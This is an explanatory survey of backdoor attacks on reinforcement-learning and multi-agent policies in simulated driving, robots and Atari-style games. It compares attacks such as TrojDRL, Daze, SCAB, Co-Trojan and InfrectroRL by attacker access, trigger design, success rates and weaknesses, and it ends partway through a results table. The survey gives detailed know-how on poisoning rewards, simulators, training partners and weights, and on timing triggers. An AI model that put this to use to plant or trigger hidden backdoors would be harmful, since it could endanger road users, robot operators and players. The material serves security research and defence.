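# Backdoor attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning in driving, robot swarms and online games

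## Multi-agent reinforcement learning and what a backdoor is

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that score well. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several such programs share an environment and affect one another, as teammates, opponents or both. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a program during training and that activates when the program receives an input the attacker chose, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the program does its job about as well as one that nobody has tampered with.

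Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, planted a backdoor in the software that steered a simulated car. On the easiest maps, the car completed all 100 test drives. But when two other cars drove past it at the same moment, it turned suddenly to the left, and it failed every drive in which this pattern appeared. The trigger was the movement of other vehicles, which makes it a behaviour trigger, and nobody interfered with the car's sensors. This was not strictly MARL, since only one car learned (from a fixed set of recorded drives) while the others followed simple rules. But the car was exposed in the same way as an agent in a multi-agent system, because other parties decided part of what it observed.

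Driving, robot swarms and online games share that exposure. In driving, a learned program controls a car among other road users, or helps several connected cars coordinate. In robot and drone swarms, many machines divide up a task, and each acts on what it can observe from its position. In online games, learned agents play with and against people, any of whom can try strange moves. Nearly all the experiments ran in simulators. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) are among the few exceptions. Both report backdoors that worked on TurtleBots, which are small wheeled research robots.

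### Learning from reward

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) use a car to explain the vocabulary of reinforcement learning in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*. An agent is anything that acts in the scene, including the car in training and each pedestrian. An observation is what the agent receives through its sensors, and it may differ from the true state of the road. The agent then takes an action, such as turning or braking, and receives a reward, a number that is positive when the car gets closer to its destination and negative when it hits something. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

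In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the return, the sum of present and future rewards:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Many algorithms also learn a value $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. For example, braking for a pedestrian loses a little time but avoids a large penalty a second later, so an accurate $Q$ is higher for braking than for driving on.

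Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns high rewards, whether the developer intended those rewards or someone else inserted them. An attacker who controls the rewards in a few rare situations can therefore teach the policy a second behaviour for those situations and leave the rest of the policy largely unchanged.

### Several agents at once

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes an environment with a state $s$ that the agents do not observe directly. At each step, every agent $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ moves the environment to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ and earns the whole team a single reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. Each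 agent then receives its own observation $o_i$.

Both $T$ and $R$ depend on the joint action, so no agent alone controls its own result. A warehouse robot can choose well at every step and still score badly because a teammate is blocking the aisle. When agents share a reward, the score alone does not show whose action earned it. Training is harder still, because each agent's environment includes other agents whose policies keep changing as they learn. In competitive settings the rewards conflict, so an opponent can gain by pushing the others into bad positions.

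Under partial observation, an agent's latest observation is rarely enough to act on. For example, a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a lorry is still there. The policy therefore works better when it depends on the agent's history $h_i$, its past observations and actions, and is written $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. Amato notes that a policy that uses only the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. Many systems use a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory with each new observation.

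An attacker can also exploit that memory. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an attack on cooperative teams, spreads a trigger over several time steps, so that no single observation has to contain the whole pattern. Testers would struggle to find such a trigger by chance because there are so many possible sequences. Even a toy problem with five possible observations at each of ten steps has $5^{10}$ sequences, almost ten million. A real camera or laser scanner produces far more, and any test programme covers only a tiny fraction of them.

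### Training together, acting apart

Developers of cooperative teams mostly use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use any helpful information, including the full state, every agent's actions and the other agents' policies. During execution, each agent acts only on its own history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the dominant approach to cooperative MARL, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists swarm robotics, autonomous vehicles and multi-drone systems among the settings that suit it.

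Three algorithms of this kind recur in the backdoor experiments. VDN (value decomposition networks) trains one value estimate per agent so that their sum approximates the value of the team's joint action, $Q_{tot} \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network, constrained so that the team's value never falls when one agent's estimate rises. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains an explicit policy for each agent using a central critic, a network that estimates how well the whole team is doing. It also limits how far each update can move a policy from its previous version.

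The mixing network and the critic are used only during training. Afterwards, the agents run separate policies, and none of the three algorithms provides a component that monitors the whole team, though developers can add one. If one agent starts to misbehave, its teammates can respond only after the change affects their own observations, and only in ways their training has prepared them for.

Another common choice is parameter sharing, in which developers train one network and copy it to every agent. Experience from all the agents then improves the same network, which speeds up learning. The agents can still behave differently, because their histories differ and because developers can feed each agent's index number into the network. *MARL-GPT* (2026) mentions that parameter sharing may reduce diversity when agents need specialised behaviour.

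Sharing a network also makes a backdoor more dangerous, because the backdoor is present in every unit that runs the network, and one trigger could set off all the units that observe it. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail in the same way because they run the same policy or software. This risk is an inference from how sharing works, and an attack can succeed without it. Fang and colleagues retrained only one agent, left its teammates' policies untouched, and still made the team lose.

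### The formal definition

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ by two conditions:

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x))$$

The expression $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for the probabilities that a policy gives to its actions on input $x$. On an ordinary input, the backdoored policy should act like a clean one, $\pi^{cl}$. The function $f_\delta$ adds the trigger $\delta$ to the input, and the policy should then switch to the attacker's target behaviour, $\pi^{tar}$. The target may be one fixed action, such as accelerating into a junction, or a broader goal, such as making the team lose.

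A trigger can be instant, like a small patch in the corner of a camera image, or sequential, spread over several steps. For a sequential trigger, $x$ has to stand for the stretch of history that the policy keeps in memory. With a behaviour trigger, another car or player moves and the sensors register the movement correctly, so the notation is misleading in suggesting that somebody edits the data.

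The term "approximately equal" does not specify how close the two policies must be. Rathbun and colleagues use a different, weaker test of stealth, which requires the backdoored policy to earn about the same return as a clean one in normal operation. Two cars can reach their destinations equally often while braking at different moments, and a developer who looks only at scores would not see the difference. Yu and colleagues report small shifts in the action probabilities of backdoored policies even when no trigger is present, and they build a detector on those shifts. A policy can therefore pass a test based on scores and still leave a statistical trace.

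Rathbun and colleagues also require that triggered states never coincide with ordinary ones. A patch that appears nowhere else easily meets this requirement, but a manoeuvre may not, since two cars sometimes overtake a third together by chance. The less specific a behaviour trigger is, the more likely it is to occur in normal use, which risks exposing the backdoor.

### Related faults and attacks

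A backdoor differs from an ordinary software fault in that an attacker chooses both the trigger and the response. The two can look exactly alike from the outside, because a driving policy with an ordinary fault may also pass its tests and then fail in a rare condition, such as low sun on a wet road. But an attacker picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to produce and that an accomplice can produce on demand, so how often it occurs in normal traffic is a poor guide to the risk.

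Data poisoning is the broader practice of corrupting what a system learns from. Some poisoning makes a policy worse at everything, so routine tests have a good chance of catching it. Attackers also often use poisoning to plant a backdoor, but then they have to keep the policy's ordinary performance intact.

Sensor attacks at run time cause a clean policy to make a mistake, for example by sticking a misleading pattern on a road sign or feeding altered images to the camera. Some backdoors also use altered sensor data as their trigger, but they require someone to have tampered with training.

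An adversarial policy is harder to distinguish from a backdoor. It is an opponent trained to exploit weaknesses that a policy already has, without access to that policy's training. As with a behaviour trigger, another player moves oddly and the victim collapses. One check is to play the same moves against several clean policies trained by the same method. If they also collapse, the weakness probably came from the method. If only the suspect policy collapses, tampering is the more likely explanation, but it isn't certain, because separate training runs of the same algorithm can produce policies with different weaknesses.

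### Measuring an attack

The team-game experiments need one number for each of the two conditions in the definition. Fang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the relative fall in winning rate when the trigger appears, measured against a clean policy:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{W_{clean} - W_{triggered}}{W_{clean}}$$

Clean performance is how well the backdoored policy does its normal task without the trigger. It is reported as the relative gap to the clean policy in both winning rate and reward.

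In an invented example, a clean team wins 80 of 100 games. The backdoored team wins 76 of 100 when no trigger appears and 12 of 100 when one does. The attack success rate is $(80 - 12)/80$, or 85%, and the loss of clean performance is $(80 - 76)/80$, or 5%. The attack success rate measures the relative drop in wins, not the share of games in which the backdoor activated. The backdoor may have activated in all 100 games with a trigger, with the team still winning 12 of them.

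The 5% difference amounts to four wins, which is well within chance with only 100 games on each side, so a developer would have no reason to be suspicious. Most developers could not make the comparison anyway, because a buyer of a trained policy does not usually have a clean version of it.

The formula also doesn't account for how a clean team performs against the same manoeuvre, because the clean winning rate comes from games without the trigger. This probably matters little in a battle game, since an enemy unit that walks through a set pattern loses time it could have used to fight. In traffic, an awkward manoeuvre by two other cars could make a clean policy drive worse too, so it would be worth testing a clean policy against the trigger there.

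Other papers use the same terms for different quantities. Rathbun and colleagues measure attack success by whether the agent takes the attacker's chosen action in triggered states, regardless of what happens afterwards. Chen and colleagues measure it as the share of drives in which the car fails to reach its destination safely. An agent could take the target action every time and its team could still win most of its games, so a 90% success rate may describe very different amounts of damage in different papers. Papers also define the poisoning rate, the share of training data or episodes that the attacker altered, in different ways. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of a driving dataset in their main tests, while Fang and colleagues set the probability of poisoning a training episode at 2% to 5%.

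## How an attacker could plant a backdoor during development

An attacker needs access to a training run to poison even 1% of it. Developers rarely make everything themselves. They buy recorded data, download simulators and code libraries, rent computing power, and sometimes start from policies that other people trained. Each supplier controls a different part of the process, so what an attacker can do depends mostly on which supplier they are or have broken into.

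Demontis and colleagues describe attackers by their goal, knowledge and capabilities. They class backdoors as integrity violations, separate from attacks that stop a system working or steal private information from it. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker knows nothing about how it learns. Capabilities cover what the attacker can change both during training and afterwards, because someone has to present the trigger once the policy is in use. They also distinguish backdoors from targeted poisoning, in which the policy misbehaves in a rare situation that nobody has to arrange, such as crossing paths with a yellow car. A behaviour trigger falls between the two because it can occur by chance or by design.

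### Writing a backdoor with rewards

TrojDRL (Kiourti and colleagues, 2020) is the usual baseline in later papers. As *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, the attacker adds a block of colour to some of the images the agent sees during training, and changes the rewards in those moments to favour a target action. This requires write access to both the observations and the rewards.

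The bonus enters the return like any other reward. Suppose that in a triggered state the attacker replaces the normal reward with a bonus $c$ for the target action $a^+$ and nothing for any other action. Write $s_a$ for the state that follows action $a$, and $V(s)$ for the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. The target action then has the highest value if

$$c + \gamma V(s_{a^+}) > \gamma V(s_a) \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

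The bonus therefore has to be larger than the loss in later reward from taking the target action. If accelerating into a junction lowers the discounted future return by 10 points compared with braking, a bonus of 15 will teach the car to accelerate but a bonus of 5 will not. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that some attackers also force the agent to take the target action in triggered states during training. The trigger and action then occur together often enough for the policy to learn the pairing.

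The attack's success also depends on when the attacker starts introducing triggers. Li and colleagues first introduced them from the start of training in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The attack success rate rose quickly, but the robot never learned its normal task, so a developer would have thrown the policy away. They got better results by waiting until the robot's scores on that task had levelled off, which requires the attacker to track its progress.

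TrojDRL's effectiveness depends heavily on the set-up. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, tested it on six Atari games and recorded the target action in 27% of triggered play in Breakout and 100% in Beam Rider. Rathbun and colleagues got 98.5% in Breakout. When they adapted TrojDRL to two simulated walking robots, whose actions are continuous values rather than choices from a short list, the policies took the target action only 20% and 26% of the time, and their untriggered scores fell to less than half of a clean policy's. Because the adaptation was their own, these results are not quite a fair test of the original method.

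TrojDRL did worse on a physical robot than in most of the games. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* tested it on a TurtleBot that steered by camera and laser scanner, with a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. TrojDRL produced the target behaviour in 34.5% of trials, against 83.5% for the paper's own attack, which trains the policy on a whole family of slightly different patches. The paper's explanation is that the attacker controls the patch but not the laser readings, so the rest of the input varies each time the patch appears. The comparison slightly favours the newer attack, which needs more access than its stated threat model allows. That model lets the attacker only insert patches into training images, but the method also adds a term to the training objective that pulls the policy towards the target action.

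### Outsourced training, shared teams and recorded data

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to be the company that trains the policy. *BACKDOORL* (2021), an attack on two-player games, assumes that the user hires an outside developer or downloads a finished policy, so the developer can alter training in any way. The user can check the program code for anything suspicious but cannot detect a backdoor by reading the weights. A cloud provider that runs someone else's training job may have much the same control over training.

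An attacker may control only one member of a cooperative team. MARNet, an early attack on such teams, requires access to its victims' observations and rewards, whereas BLAST requires only retraining one agent. The attacker must then get that agent accepted into the team, which is plausible when several firms supply robots to one site. It is less plausible when a single developer trains one network and copies it to every unit, because the attacker has no separate agent to supply. A participant whose experience feeds into the shared network could still poison it, but that is closer to poisoning a dataset.

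Datasets matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed collection of records without interacting with the environment. Each record holds an observation, the action taken, the reward and what happened next. Li and colleagues describe BAFFLE, the standard attack in this setting, as poisoning a small fraction of such a dataset, enough to degrade the agent's performance badly. The attacker can do this by supplying records, without access to the training machine. Labelling the records may also be enough, for example as a contractor who annotates driving scenes, since false labels produce false rewards if the developer computes rewards from them.

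Chen and colleagues trained their backdoored car on a poisoned dataset of this kind. Unlike an attacker inside a live training run, one who poisons a dataset cannot adjust the poison to what the policy has learned so far. The dataset also stays on the developer's disk, where anyone can search it again when a new detection method comes out.

### A simulator that never sees the rewards

A robot simulator typically receives an action, works out the physics and returns the next state. The developer's own code then calculates the reward. Whoever wrote the simulator can't read or change the rewards, so they can't use TrojDRL. Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack called Daze for an attacker in this position.

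Occasionally the malicious simulator returns a state with the trigger in it. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the clean state and training continues. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. A robot that moves at random tends to fall over or crash, so the developer's own reward function gives it a low score. Because the attacker can't add a bonus for the target action, Daze lowers the right-hand side of the inequality above for every other action instead of raising the left-hand side.

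Rathbun and colleagues prove that any optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is also optimal for the developer's real task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never optimal, which is a mild condition for robots. A bigger limitation is that real training only approximates an optimal policy, so experiments are needed to measure how close it gets.

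Researchers trained policies on three simulated bodies with triggers in 1% of time steps. The policies took the target action, or one very close to it, in 92% to 99% of triggered states, and their ordinary scores stayed close to those of clean policies. In Hopper, the simulator had to override the agent in only 0.3% of steps. The trigger in these tests was an artificial flag added to the state, which is very easy to recognise. In two further tasks that used simulated depth-camera images, the trigger was part of the picture, and the success rates were still 92% and 93%.

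The researchers then ran those two policies on real robots. A TurtleBot crossing an intersection accelerated into the other robot when the trigger was present, and a robot waiter swerved and dropped the ball it was carrying. These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rate over repeated physical trials.

Daze requires the least knowledge of the victim's task of any of these attacks, because the attacker does not know what the robot is for. One tampered simulator could affect everyone who trains policies in it. However, the tampering is in program code, where a careful reader could find it, so Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators. But they warn that the overrides resemble domain randomisation, the ordinary practice of varying a simulator at random so that policies cope better with the real world.

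### Training partners that play to lose

Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning need other agents to train with, and a developer may download these ready-made, as opponents for a game or drivers for a simulated road. Liu and colleagues studied what a malicious training partner could achieve with only the access an honest one has, which is to observe the game and make legal moves. They call the attack SCAB, for supply-chain backdoor.

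The partner has three parts, all trained before it meets the victim. The first is a policy that plays the game normally and competently. The second is a policy that loses as fast as possible, trained against several opponents that were trying not to win so that it can lose to any opponent. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Surround, a game about trapping the opponent, it drives into the nearest wall. The third is a detector that infers the victim's last move from changes on the screen, and it was over 99.5% accurate.

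During training the partner mostly plays to win, but it occasionally performs the trigger, which in the main tests was to do nothing for four steps. If the victim happens to respond with the target sequence of moves, the partner plays to lose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward, then returns to normal play. If the victim does something else, the partner keeps trying to win. The victim's training algorithm learns, correctly, that a certain response to a motionless opponent tends to be followed by easily gained reward. In terms of the inequality, the attacker cannot add a bonus $c$, but can raise $V(s_{a^+})$, the value of the situation that follows the target action.

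In the abstract, Liu and colleagues report that poisoning 3% of training experience activated over 90% of triggered actions and cut the victim's average return by 80%. Those figures are the best cases among the twelve combinations of game, training algorithm and network they tested at the 3% setting. PPO in the table is the single-agent form of MAPPO, and DQN is an older algorithm that learns $Q$ values. The convolutional networks received only the ten most recent frames, while the recurrent networks also retained information from earlier frames.

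| Game | Network | Triggers that worked (PPO / DQN) | Fall in return, triggers in 30% of play (PPO / DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Convolutional | 34% / 31% | 39% / 34% |
| Pong | Recurrent | 48% / 39% | 74% / 61% |
| Boxing | Convolutional | 35% / 34% | 35% / 28% |
| Boxing | Recurrent | 91% / 87% | 84% / 66% |
| Surround | Convolutional | 67% / 53% | 44% / 37% |
| Surround | Recurrent | 83% / 84% | 92% / 86% |

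Only one combination had a success rate above 90%, and only three lost more than 80% of their return. Those losses required an opponent who spent 30% of the game performing triggers. When the opponent spent 5% of the game on them, the Boxing policy with the 91% success rate lost about 9% of its return. A return of zero in these games means an even match, so even the worst-hit victim went from winning easily to playing roughly even matches.

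Recurrent networks were more vulnerable in every pairing in the table. This makes sense because the reward for obeying the trigger arrives late, and a policy with a longer memory can more easily connect that reward to the trigger. Pong, where a player can do well while ignoring the opponent, was mostly harder to attack than Boxing or Surround. Policies for traffic and teamwork have to pay attention to others and usually have some memory, so they are likely to be among the more vulnerable, although nobody ran SCAB on such policies.

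Liu and colleagues also describe the attack as hard to notice during training, but the evidence is mixed. With triggers at 1%, clean and attacked training runs had nearly identical scores. At 3%, the attacked convolutional PPO policy for Pong scored 15.3 against a normal opponent, about a fifth below the clean policy's 18.9. At 5%, it scored 12.2. A developer who knew what score to expect would probably notice the difference, but one training a new kind of policy would have nothing to compare it with.

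Two of the smaller experiments come closer to multi-agent teams. In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, one malicious opponent implanted the backdoor in both members of the other team, with success rates of 39% and 38%. In another version, the malicious agent was the victim's own teammate. Losing on purpose would not reward a teammate, so the agent punished the victim whenever it failed to make the target moves. This attack had a success rate of 42%, and the victim's return fell from 10.0 to 3.3 when triggers were present in 30% of play. Liu and colleagues ran the same test on a clean victim, whose return fell only from 12.1 to 10.4. A teammate who keeps standing still therefore does some harm even without a backdoor, but the backdoor caused most of the damage.

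Liu and colleagues also acknowledge a practical weakness in the attack. The partner has to keep count of rewards and switch between behaviours, which a plain neural network does not do, so the attacker would have to ship the partner with extra program code that a buyer could inspect or refuse.

The researchers tried to improve the attack by training a separate agent to choose the best moments for the trigger, but this backfired. The backdoor seemed to work over 80% of the time during training, but it worked only 12% to 26% of the time in tests on Pong. The separate agent had learned to perform the trigger when the victim was likely to make the target moves anyway.

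### Policies exchanged between agents

In some decentralised systems, each agent trains in its own surroundings and the agents then pool what they have learned. Robots at different sites could do this without sending their raw data anywhere. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, study a simple version in which the shared policy is the average of everyone's policies:

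$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

A participant could submit a policy containing a complete backdoor, but it might look odd beside the others. In Gao and colleagues' Co-Trojan attack, several malicious participants split the backdoor between them. They divide the trigger $f$ into parts $f_1, \dots, f_N$, each of which changes a different aspect of the observation that hardly varies in normal operation. Each attacker trains a policy containing one piece of the backdoor, and averaging the participants' policies combines the pieces. The attackers only need to take part in the exchange and coordinate with each other, without access to anyone else's training.

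The paper's theorem is meant to show that the assembled policy comes close to the intended one. It assumes that the local policies all converge to the same optimum, that triggered observations stay below a size $B$, and that the policy is smooth, meaning that changing an observation by some distance changes the action probabilities by at most $L$ times that distance. From this Gao and colleagues derive

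$$\left\| \pi(s+f) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(s+f_i) \right\| \le 2LB.$$

This guarantee is weak. The bound is a constant that does not shrink with more training or more attackers. If ordinary observations also stay below size $B$, the same smoothness assumption puts the untriggered behaviour $\pi(s)$ within $2LB$ of the triggered behaviour $\pi(s+f)$, so a policy that ignored the trigger completely would also satisfy the theorem. The evidence for Co-Trojan comes instead from experiments on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. Gao and colleagues present score curves in which triggered scores fall well below clean ones, and about as far as under TrojDRL. They argue that a policy with one piece of a backdoor is harder to detect than one with all of it. This is plausible, but the experiments measured scores and did not test the fragments against a detector. Research on federated training,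 in which a server combines updates from many participants, has produced defences for a closely related problem.

Attackers who have not agreed on a plan may interfere with each other. Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, let several attackers poison the same model simultaneously and found a low collective success rate across many configurations, including some in which the attackers cooperated. This result is in tension with Co-Trojan, but their models were classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, and their attackers poisoned data rather than exchanging policies. The same interference might occur in reinforcement learning, for instance if two attackers reward different responses to similar triggers, so that neither response is clearly the best. An open data-sharing scheme might then be somewhat safer than the single-attacker experiments imply, but relying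 on this would be unwise because attackers have good reason to avoid targets that others are also attacking.

### Downloaded models, libraries and updates

An attacker can also plant a backdoor after training. Vyas and colleagues describe an attack, InfrectroRL, that edits a trained policy's weights directly. It modifies one neuron in each layer so that the first responds only to the trigger pixels and the later ones amplify its signal until it determines the output. The attacker needs a copy of the model and a few minutes of computing, but no training data or contact with the original developer. The attacker must then get the altered file to a user, for example by uploading it to a public repository under a name similar to the original's.

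On six Atari games, the edited policies took the target action more than 99% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they kept between 85% and 100% of a clean policy's performance, so the edit noticeably reduced performance in some games. The attacker must know exactly which inputs the trigger will change, which is easy when the trigger is pixels in the corner of a game screen but much harder when it is the movements of another car.

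An attacker could also replace the policy file later, in a software update. The backdoored policy would then reach every vehicle or robot that installs the update, including units that passed their safety tests with a clean policy. Vyas and colleagues did not test this, but the method does not depend on when the swap happens.

Their other attack, TrojanentRL, targets the code that developers train with. It alters observations and rewards in the rollout buffer, the library component that stores the agent's recent experience. It is essentially TrojDRL delivered through a library. Vyas and colleagues stress that it survives retraining from scratch, but this is true only if the developer reuses the corrupted component. Starting again with a clean copy of the library removes it.

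The table sets the attacks side by side, roughly from the most access to the least.

| Attack | Who could carry it out | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACKDOORL | A firm hired to train the policy | The whole of training | Nothing |
| TrojDRL | Someone inside the training run | Observations and rewards | The policy's weights |
| TrojanentRL | The supplier of a code library | Observations and rewards that pass through one component | The rest of the training code |
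| BLAST | The supplier of one team member | That member's training | The teammates' policies |
| BAFFLE | A supplier of recorded data | Part of the dataset | The training run |
| InfrectroRL | Anyone who can replace a finished model | The weights | Training data and the training run |
| Daze | The supplier of a simulator | States returned and actions carried out | Rewards |
| Co-Trojan | Several participants in a policy exchange | Their own policies | Everyone else's training |
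| SCAB | The supplier of a training partner | The partner's moves | The victim's observations, rewards and weights |

### Easier ways to do harm

Most of this research is open to the objection that someone who can rewrite a developer's rewards could also steal the code, install ordinary malware or wreck the product, and so would have little reason to plant a backdoor. Liu and colleagues raise this objection against earlier attacks, writing that the level of control these assume would remove the need to attack at all. They answer it with SCAB, in which the attacker supplies a training partner and has no such control.

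The answer is only partly convincing, because code that runs on a developer's machine can also carry ordinary malware. SCAB's partner needs code to run alongside its network, and Daze is a simulator that the developer installs. The answer is more convincing where the attacker supplies only data or weights, or where the developer runs outside code in an isolated environment that malware cannot escape.

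Unlike malware on a training machine, a backdoor travels inside the policy to machines that the attacker may never be able to reach, and it stays there after the attacker has lost access to the developer's systems. Security staff know how to scan program code for malware, but nobody can read a policy's weights that way. When the backdoor activates, the result may also look like an ordinary mistake by the policy, which helps an attacker who wants to avoid blame.

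A backdoor triggered by behaviour needs an accomplice at the scene, and an accomplice in a car can cause a crash without a backdoor by braking hard in front of someone. Against one vehicle, a backdoor therefore offers little beyond deniability. It makes more sense against a target that exists in thousands of copies, or where the accomplice can act remotely and repeatedly at little risk, as an opponent in an online game can. An attacker with simple aims would probably choose another method. The published experiments show that these attacks can work, but they contain almost no evidence about who would want to use them.

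### Recorded cases

None of these papers records a backdoored reinforcement-learning policy in actual use, and every backdoor they describe was planted by researchers in their own systems. To show that the supply-chain threat is realistic, Vyas and colleagues list three incidents from general software. The AIJacking weakness let an attacker take over the old name of a renamed Hugging Face account. Torchtriton was a malicious package that shared its name with a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch, so some installations fetched the wrong one. The third incident was a backdoor in the XZ compression tools, catalogued as CVE-2024-3094. These incidents show that attackers can get into, or close to, the channels through which developers obtain code and models, but none involved a learned policy.

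The lack of cases is weak evidence in either direction. A backdoor whose trigger never appears causes no incident to investigate. If one did activate in a car or a warehouse robot, investigators might well record the incident as an ordinary software fault.

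## How other vehicles, robots or players could set a backdoor off

An attacker needs access to the victim's sensors or software long after training has ended to show it the coloured block that TrojDRL uses as a trigger. Triggers based on another agent's behaviour do not require this access. In *BACKDOORL*'s example, an attacker drives a car near a self-driving one, which changes what the victim's camera records, although the attacker cannot make a landmark disappear.

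*PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, writes a trigger placed directly in the observation as

$$s_{trg} = m \odot s + (1-m) \odot \Delta.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the original values stay and 0 where the attacker's pattern $\Delta$ replaces them, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With a behaviour trigger, the attacker chooses only an action, $a^{adv}$, and the environment produces the next state:

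$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a^{vic}_t, a^{adv}_t).$$

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-agent model to study hidden triggers. In the model, the victim's observations depend on its own action, $a^{vic}$, and on physics and line of sight, as well as on the attacker.

A developer can't solve the problem by training the policy to ignore others, because a car has to react to other cars to avoid hitting them. Filtering the sensor data won't help either, since the data are correct. A manoeuvre may be more convincing than the printed patch in the TurtleBot tests, because both the camera and the laser scanner detect a car that pulls out. But the attacker does not control the victim's speed or the other traffic, so the same manoeuvre will look slightly different each time.

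### Triggers spread over time

A behaviour trigger can appear all at once, like a patch in an image. In Stop-and-Go, an earlier attack on traffic-control policies, the trigger was a particular combination of vehicle positions and speeds, so a record of that one moment would contain the whole trigger.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a trigger by how successive observations relate to each other. One of their examples uses three readings:

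$$d_1 - d_2 < 20 \quad \text{and} \quad d_3 - d_2 > 10.$$

Readings of 50, 40 and 55 satisfy both conditions, but the same readings in reverse order do not because the final rise is exactly 10. A filter that checks one reading at a time would not flag either series.

The experiment used a single agent that assigned computing jobs to ten virtual machines. An attacker could deliver the trigger as an ordinary customer by submitting jobs in the right order. During training, the reward $r$, which lay between 0 and 1, was replaced with $1-r$ for three to seven steps after each trigger. On average, the backdoored policies kept 97.8% of a clean policy's performance, and performance dropped in 97.5% of cases where a trigger appeared.

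Even when each reading looks ordinary, the change from one to the next may be unusual. One of the four triggers tested required the third job to exceed the second by 90 to 100 units. This condition appears to refer to job length, which had a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. If so, a rise of 90 or more would occur in fewer than one in a thousand consecutive pairs, and a monitor that compared neighbouring jobs might notice it.

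### What memory adds

A policy needs memory to recognise a sequence. In a recurrent network, that memory is a list of numbers $z_t$:

$$z_t = g(z_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid z_t).$$

Suppose the trigger is a car ahead that brakes, moves left, moves back and brakes again. Training could shape $g$ so that some combination of the numbers in $z_t$ rises after each manoeuvre in the right order and falls back if the next one does not follow. The policy still drives normally after three manoeuvres, but the fourth pushes the combination past the point where the chosen action changes. The network can learn this counter from rewards that change only after the complete sequence, so nobody has to program it.

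The memory doesn't have to be recurrent. The ten-frame input of SCAB's convolutional victims was long enough to contain a four-step trigger.

Memory also lets the response outlast the trigger. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a grid with holes in it while seeing only the squares next to it. The user's destination was at the top right, but after a trigger the agent headed for the attacker's destination at the top left. Yu, Liu and colleagues describe the effect of this attack as persisting after the trigger has occurred.

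A policy can remember for only a limited time. Yu, Liu and colleagues kept both the trigger and the response to at most ten steps, because longer memories need larger networks and more training. Their most complicated trigger, which contained an if-then-else condition, was slow to train until they added neurons or layers. BACKDOORL predicts that its network, a recurrent type called an LSTM (long short-term memory), will remember for hundreds of steps at most, with the memory gradually fading.

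### An opponent that stands still

*BACKDOORL* used an opponent's actions as the trigger in four contests between simulated agents. Two were versions of Run to Goal, one with four-legged "ants" and one with humanoids, in which two agents race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to get past another. In Sumo, a humanoid wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls.

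The researchers first trained a policy to lose quickly by reversing the game's reward and adding a penalty for every step. In humanoid Run to Goal, this policy failed after 54 steps on average, while an agent that did nothing took 110. Speed matters because the victim has to lose before its memory of the trigger fades.

They then wrote a program that played to win until the opponent performed the trigger, and played to lose from then on. They recorded its games and trained an LSTM to imitate them. The program used a marker that showed when the trigger was active, but they left this marker out of the recordings, so the network had to learn the trigger from the opponent's movements.

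The trigger in the main tests was simply to stand still. The table gives the victim's results over 1,000 games per condition.

| Contest | Wins without → with trigger | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall | Losses without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 26.1 | 52% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 37.2 | 79% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
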